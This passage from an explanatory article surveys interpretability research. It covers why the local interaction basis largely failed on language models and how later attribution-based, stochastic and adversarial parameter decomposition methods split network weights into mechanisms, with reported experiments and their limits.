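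The interaction graph was not much clearer. It correctly showed that position influences most of what the attention layer computes, which researchers already knew. The remaining interactions across both the attention and MLP layers were too dense to follow by hand. The clustering algorithm found no evidence of modules in either language model.

In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. That would still leave about 29,000 to 118,000 of the roughly 590,000 possible interactions between two sets of 768 features. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means about 10% higher perplexity, and the researchers stressed that the threshold was arbitrary and that such a rise is not negligible. LIB was slightly sparser than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser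 in every attention and MLP layer. Apollo Research was blunter in its online summary than in the paper, describing the gain in sparsity as slight for TinyStories-1M and absent for GPT2-small, and calling the work "mostly a negative result".

### Why it may have failed on language models

Apollo Research suspected that the main problem was the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The researchers had made this assumption because it was the easiest place to start, and because they wanted to try a different approach from other groups, many of which were already working on superposition.

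*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post written at the same organization, has an example that shows both the appeal of LIB's approach and this limitation. Suppose ten neurons approximate the function x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. PCA on the activations need not find that sum, because nothing in the activations distinguishes it. A reader pointed out in the comments that PCA on the gradients finds it immediately, since every gradient is a multiple of the weights in the sum. LIB would find it for the same reason. But the post also describes 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. LIB could have at most 40,000 axes there, so at least half of the functions could not have their own axis. The post lists methods that combine activations and gradients among those that make better use of a network's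 structure, but expresses doubt that any public method could handle all of its examples.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. The researchers had the subjective impression that sparse autoencoders, which learn an overcomplete set of directions and describe each activation vector with a few of them, gave more interpretable features than LIB, but they did not compare how sparsely the two kinds of features interact. Even if features are overcomplete, LIB's other assumptions may also have contributed to the failure, including the assumption that first derivatives capture what matters.

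A reader of Apollo Research's online summary raised a problem of this kind. Attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into averaging weights. With two positions and scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is only about 0.00005. A direction that controls these scores would seem to have almost no effect, although a large enough change could redirect the head's attention completely. Another participant replied in the summary's comments, doubting that this was the cause because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results, and favoring overcomplete features as the explanation. The reply gave no figures for the path experiment, so it is hard to say how thoroughly that experiment rules out the problem.

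Lack of data is another possible cause. For GPT2-small, the researchers ran PCA on 51 million tokens but collected Jacobians on only 512,000, which took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. For TinyStories-1M, they collected Jacobians on 10 million tokens, about 20 times as many for a model with a twelfth of the width. They acknowledged that the larger sample might explain LIB's better results on the smaller model. But they decided against a larger run on GPT2-small because they thought that even raising the share of removable interactions from 80% to 90% would not make the model understandable.

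That reply rests on the untested assumption that more data would help GPT2-small about as much as it may have helped TinyStories-1M. The TinyStories-1M results are better evidence, because LIB still gave no modules and no clear gain in interpretability there, despite far more data and a much smaller model. More data might well have improved the basis for GPT2-small, but a lack of data is unlikely to have been the main problem.

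The choice of PCA as the baseline also limits what can be concluded from the successes. Apollo Research called PCA a minimal baseline, chosen because LIB is meant to improve on it. It did not compare LIB with individual neurons, sparse autoencoders or a random rotation of the whitened activations. The results on images therefore show that taking the next layer into account can improve on PCA, but they don't show that LIB's rotation is the best way to do so. For the language models, the weak baseline makes the negative result more convincing, because LIB hardly improved on a method that ignores what the network does with its activations.

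The theory of degeneracy predicts that networks need fewer parameters than they have, while superposition implies that they have more features than dimensions. In a comment on Apollo Research's summary, a reader addressed this tension, arguing that the best basis for the weights could be smaller than the space they occupy even if the best basis for the activations is overcomplete. The reader added that this would require a "quite special" and perhaps fragile relationship to the data. Superposition already depends on such a relationship, because it needs few features to be active at once. If the data changed so that many were active at once, parameter changes that had seemed to make no difference might begin to matter. LIB's failure is therefore stronger evidence against its choice of axes for the activations than against the idea that many of a network's parameters are redundant.

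## From activation directions to parameter components

If a layer has more features than dimensions, one remedy is to look for an overcomplete set of directions, as sparse autoencoders do. The team at Apollo Research decided instead to stop decomposing activations and proposed decomposing a network's parameters, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., January 2025). Mendel and Heimersheim, who had worked on the 2024 papers, were among the coauthors.

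The team also had reasons other than LIB's failure. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with sizable errors, and a larger autoencoder tends to replace broad features with narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. Feature splitting also occurs in transcoders, which imitate a layer's output using sparsely active directions. Even if a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a larger transcoder can keep finding narrower directions, so the description of a simple operation keeps growing. The team also wrote that even if features in successive layers are rarely active, "there is no reason to expect the connections between them to be sparse", which was LIB's original concern.

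In an interview with Filan (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*), senior author Lee Sharkey described the change of approach as combining his doubts about sparse autoencoders with Bushnaq's ideas about a foundation for decomposing networks. He said the new method focuses "more on the computations, rather than the results of the computations".

### Three losses

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) treats all of a network's weights as one vector, θ*. It learns a set of parameter components P_c, which are vectors of the same length that add up to θ*. Each component is meant to be one mechanism. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but they can form a single component.

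The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.

The minimality loss favors decompositions that need only a few components on any given input. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only their sum, and penalizes any difference from the original output. In practice, k is set for a whole batch of inputs.

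The simplicity loss favors components whose matrices have low rank, meaning that they read from and write to few independent directions. Rank is hard to train on because it changes in jumps, so APD instead penalizes the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the matrices in active components, with p between 0 and 1. For p = 1/2, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with one singular value of 1 and about 1.7 for a matrix with two singular values of 0.71, although the squared entries of the two matrices have nearly the same sum.

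All three losses are necessary. A single component equal to the whole network would be faithful, and only one component would be active on any input, but it would not be simple. Making every weight its own component would be faithful and simple, but a great many components would be active on a typical input.

LIB and APD both look for free directions, which links APD to the earlier theory. LIB removed directions that are free on the whole dataset, whereas APD looks for directions that are free on some inputs and needed on others. Braun and colleagues say that research on degeneracy directly inspired their work. They also require that an unused component can be removed entirely, not just changed slightly.

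### Five features in two dimensions

The clearest example is a small network that compresses five numbers into two and tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns. Each column is one feature's direction in the hidden layer, and the five directions form the pentagon from the earlier illustration of superposition. A basis for this layer, whether from PCA or LIB, has at most two directions, so at least three features cannot have their own axis. Standard factorizations of W also return at most two pieces, because W has rank two.

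But W contains ten numbers, so its parameter space has enough dimensions for five components. Component 1 can be a copy of W with every column except the first set to zero, and the other four can be built the same way. The five components add up to W, and each has rank one. They give five directions in the hidden layer without being overcomplete in parameter space.

Suppose each column has length 1 and each output has a bias of −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the full network computes (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) before adding the bias, and its output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Component 1 alone computes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) before the bias and gives the same output, so the other four components are not needed on this input, although each is needed on other inputs.

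The match is not always exact. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the full network's output for feature 2 is 0.31, even though feature 2 is absent, because its direction lies between theirs. With only components 1 and 3, that output is 0. To reproduce the full network's error, component 1 or 3 would have to include a little of column 2.

When Braun and colleagues trained APD on this network, the learned components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. But they were only 0.89 times as long. The team suspected that the components were partly fitted to errors of the kind just described. On a network with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio 0.94. Training on the five-feature network was very brittle and needed an adjustment that did not help elsewhere.

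### More functions than neurons

The second experiment used a network with 50 neurons, trained to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. The team started with 130 components because some stop being used during training. APD found one component for each of the 100 functions, again with some shrinkage. Removing half of the components usually had little effect if the ones for the active inputs remained, but did much more damage if the removed half included them. Some components also computed part of a second function.

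In the third experiment, the team divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD still found components for individual functions, now spread over both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

These networks were tiny, and the method was too computationally demanding for much larger ones. Each component is as large as the network itself, so a thousand components for a network with a million parameters contain a billion numbers. APD also worked only for a narrow range of settings. It was especially sensitive to k, which researchers would not know in advance for a real network. Its gradient estimates can also miss the importance of an attention head whose softmax is saturated, a problem that a reader had raised about LIB.

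Researchers also have some doubt about what the 50-neuron network shows. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation". Later in 2025, Heimersheim, one of APD's main developers, co-wrote a critique with Jai Bhagat and two others, *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) refers readers to it for a discussion of how the network may work, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to the dispute. The dispute matters more for what the experiment implies about real networks than for whether APD found the parts of this one.

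### Decomposing gradients instead

In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey tried a related method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. For each input, they computed the gradient of the difference between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then learned a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct any one of these gradients. Unlike APD's components, the directions do not have to add up to the network's weights.

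On the five-feature network, the method found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The error was 6.4% on a network whose mechanisms shared weights, and 32% on one that squared its inputs. The researchers also decomposed one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. Most seemed interpretable, including one for predicting "you" after "Thank", but the error was 40%. They called these results preliminary and had done little tuning. The method also uses gradients to estimate the effects of larger changes. This worked well on the toy networks but may fail elsewhere.

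### Random ablations

Bushnaq and Sharkey still listed Apollo as their affiliation on that paper. By June 2025, they and Braun had moved to Goodfire, where they published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on SPD at Apollo, and Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* credits Apollo with much of the groundwork.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

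W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent can be stored as 2,000 numbers instead of a million. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so superposition is not an obstacle. But a mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several layers now consists of several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

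SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed k with small auxiliary networks that learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on a given input. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so it stays intact if g is 1 and may be partly or entirely removed if g is 0. One loss penalizes changes in the output and another penalizes high values of g. A subcomponent should therefore get a low g only if removing any amount of it, along with any amount of the other unimportant subcomponents, leaves the output unchanged.

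On the five-feature network, the subcomponents matched the true columns with a similarity of 1.000 and a length ratio of 0.993, so almost no shrinkage remained. The team then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into the middle of the network, which left its output unchanged. SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, and left the rest close to zero. APD failed on this network. SPD also decomposed a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, although its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

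SPD and APD gave different results for the 50-neuron network. APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs onward into roughly one piece per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always needed together, which makes the whole matrix a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's result was wrong because k had been poorly chosen. They acknowledged that they had not originally known which result was correct, so this part of the experiment had not tested APD against a known answer. SPD itself splits the matrix into about 100 pieces if the penalty on importance is too strong, but the output then becomes noticeably less accurate, so researchers can tell that something is wrong.

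### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging way to ablate the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, because random ablations can easily miss it.

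A decomposition should work with every combination of unimportant components switched on or off, because weaker tests are easy to pass. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training text, which gives the right output on that text, and treat all the others as unimportant there. Keeping only the important component would then always give the right output, but the components would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing about the network. Leaving some of the others switched on would expose the problem.

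VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because otherwise a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations. For each matrix, it puts whatever the subcomponents fail to capture into a remainder, which it trains to be small and unnecessary.

The decomposition of the model's 24 matrices (excluding the embeddings) used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were active at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text without the remainders. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that it took to reach the same performance.

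| Parts of the model in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 corresponds to about a 36% rise in perplexity, so the active subcomponents leave out a good deal of what the model does.

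VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a better trade-off, although it still performed better than transcoders when the test differed from the training objective. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

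The two methods differed more clearly in feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

One case study shows why the choice of ablation test matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing certain second-layer attention subcomponents lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from a circuit extracted for the prediction lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation. When the circuit's subcomponents were instead weighted by their predicted importance, the probability stayed near 1, which would have suggested that the second-layer attention didn't matter.

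The team also edited the model by hand, choosing a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons and changing its writing direction to favor the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers had picked a task for which the model had specialized subcomponents, so the edit shows that a person can use the decomposition to change a model, but not that this is generally a better way to do it.

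The decomposition also falls short of its own standard, because ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changes the output a great deal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging ablation, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects of unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. The decomposed model is also very small for a language model, with 67 million parameters.

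### Decomposing only part of a network

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduces a method that reduces the compute needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that matter for a chosen task. It trains on texts chosen for that task alongside general text. On the chosen texts, a few subcomponents have to reproduce the output without the remainder of the weights. On general text, the remainder is always available and can handle everything else. Without the general text, the subcomponents would be arbitrary in directions that the chosen texts never use, and removing them could damage the rest of the model.

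The method also extracted 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, from the same four-layer model. This used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but did much worse on every other language tested, with divergences of 2 or more.

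The researchers also decomposed a 12-layer model, with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which usually end in "np" and "pd". By removing some of the 248 subcomponents they found, they could erase either completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed each line with the other's abbreviation. The method does not train for such swaps, so their success is better evidence that the subcomponents reflect real mechanisms than accurate reconstruction alone. But short memorized phrases are an easy case, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that the method may miss redundant mechanisms when one of them is enough to reproduce the output.

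### Does the description still depend on the parameters?

The 2024 theory aimed for a description that doesn't depend on how the network is parameterized, whereas APD's components must add up to one particular parameter setting. Braun and colleagues still kept a version of the original aim, writing that their method should ideally be unaffected by parameter changes that don't alter the underlying algorithm.

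APD's losses are not invariant even to the rescaling that every ReLU network allows. Take a neuron with one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1. Doubling the first and halving the second raises the simplicity penalty with p = 1/2 from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1.41 + 0.71 = 2.12. If the components' sum is off by 10% for each weight, the same rescaling raises the total squared error from 0.02 to 0.0425. APD could therefore favor different decompositions of two networks that compute the same function. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

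By the same reasoning, SPD and VPD should depend less on such rescaling. They don't penalize the size of singular values, and a rank-one matrix stays rank one when its rows or columns are rescaled. If the subcomponents add up exactly to the old weights, rescaled versions add up exactly to the new ones, and removing any of them has the same effect as before. The same holds for the invertible matrix that can be inserted between an attention head's value and output matrices. The subcomponents' entries change, but the list of mechanisms and the inputs that use them can stay the same.

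This does not extend to changes that move a computation between layers. Rank is defined separately for each matrix, so a mechanism spread over several layers may seem more complex than an equivalent one in a single layer. Braun and colleagues speculated that a variant of the local learning coefficient might be a better measure of simplicity. The 2026 VPD paper still uses rank and frequency, and describes the choice of measure as an open problem.

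Decomposing the same parameters can give different results. For full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random seeds, the average similarity between best-matching subcomponents was only 0.51 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions. Some variation is harmless, because a mechanism of rank two or more can be divided into rank-one pieces in many ways. The targeted decompositions of the two Python lines agreed more closely, especially in their reading directions.
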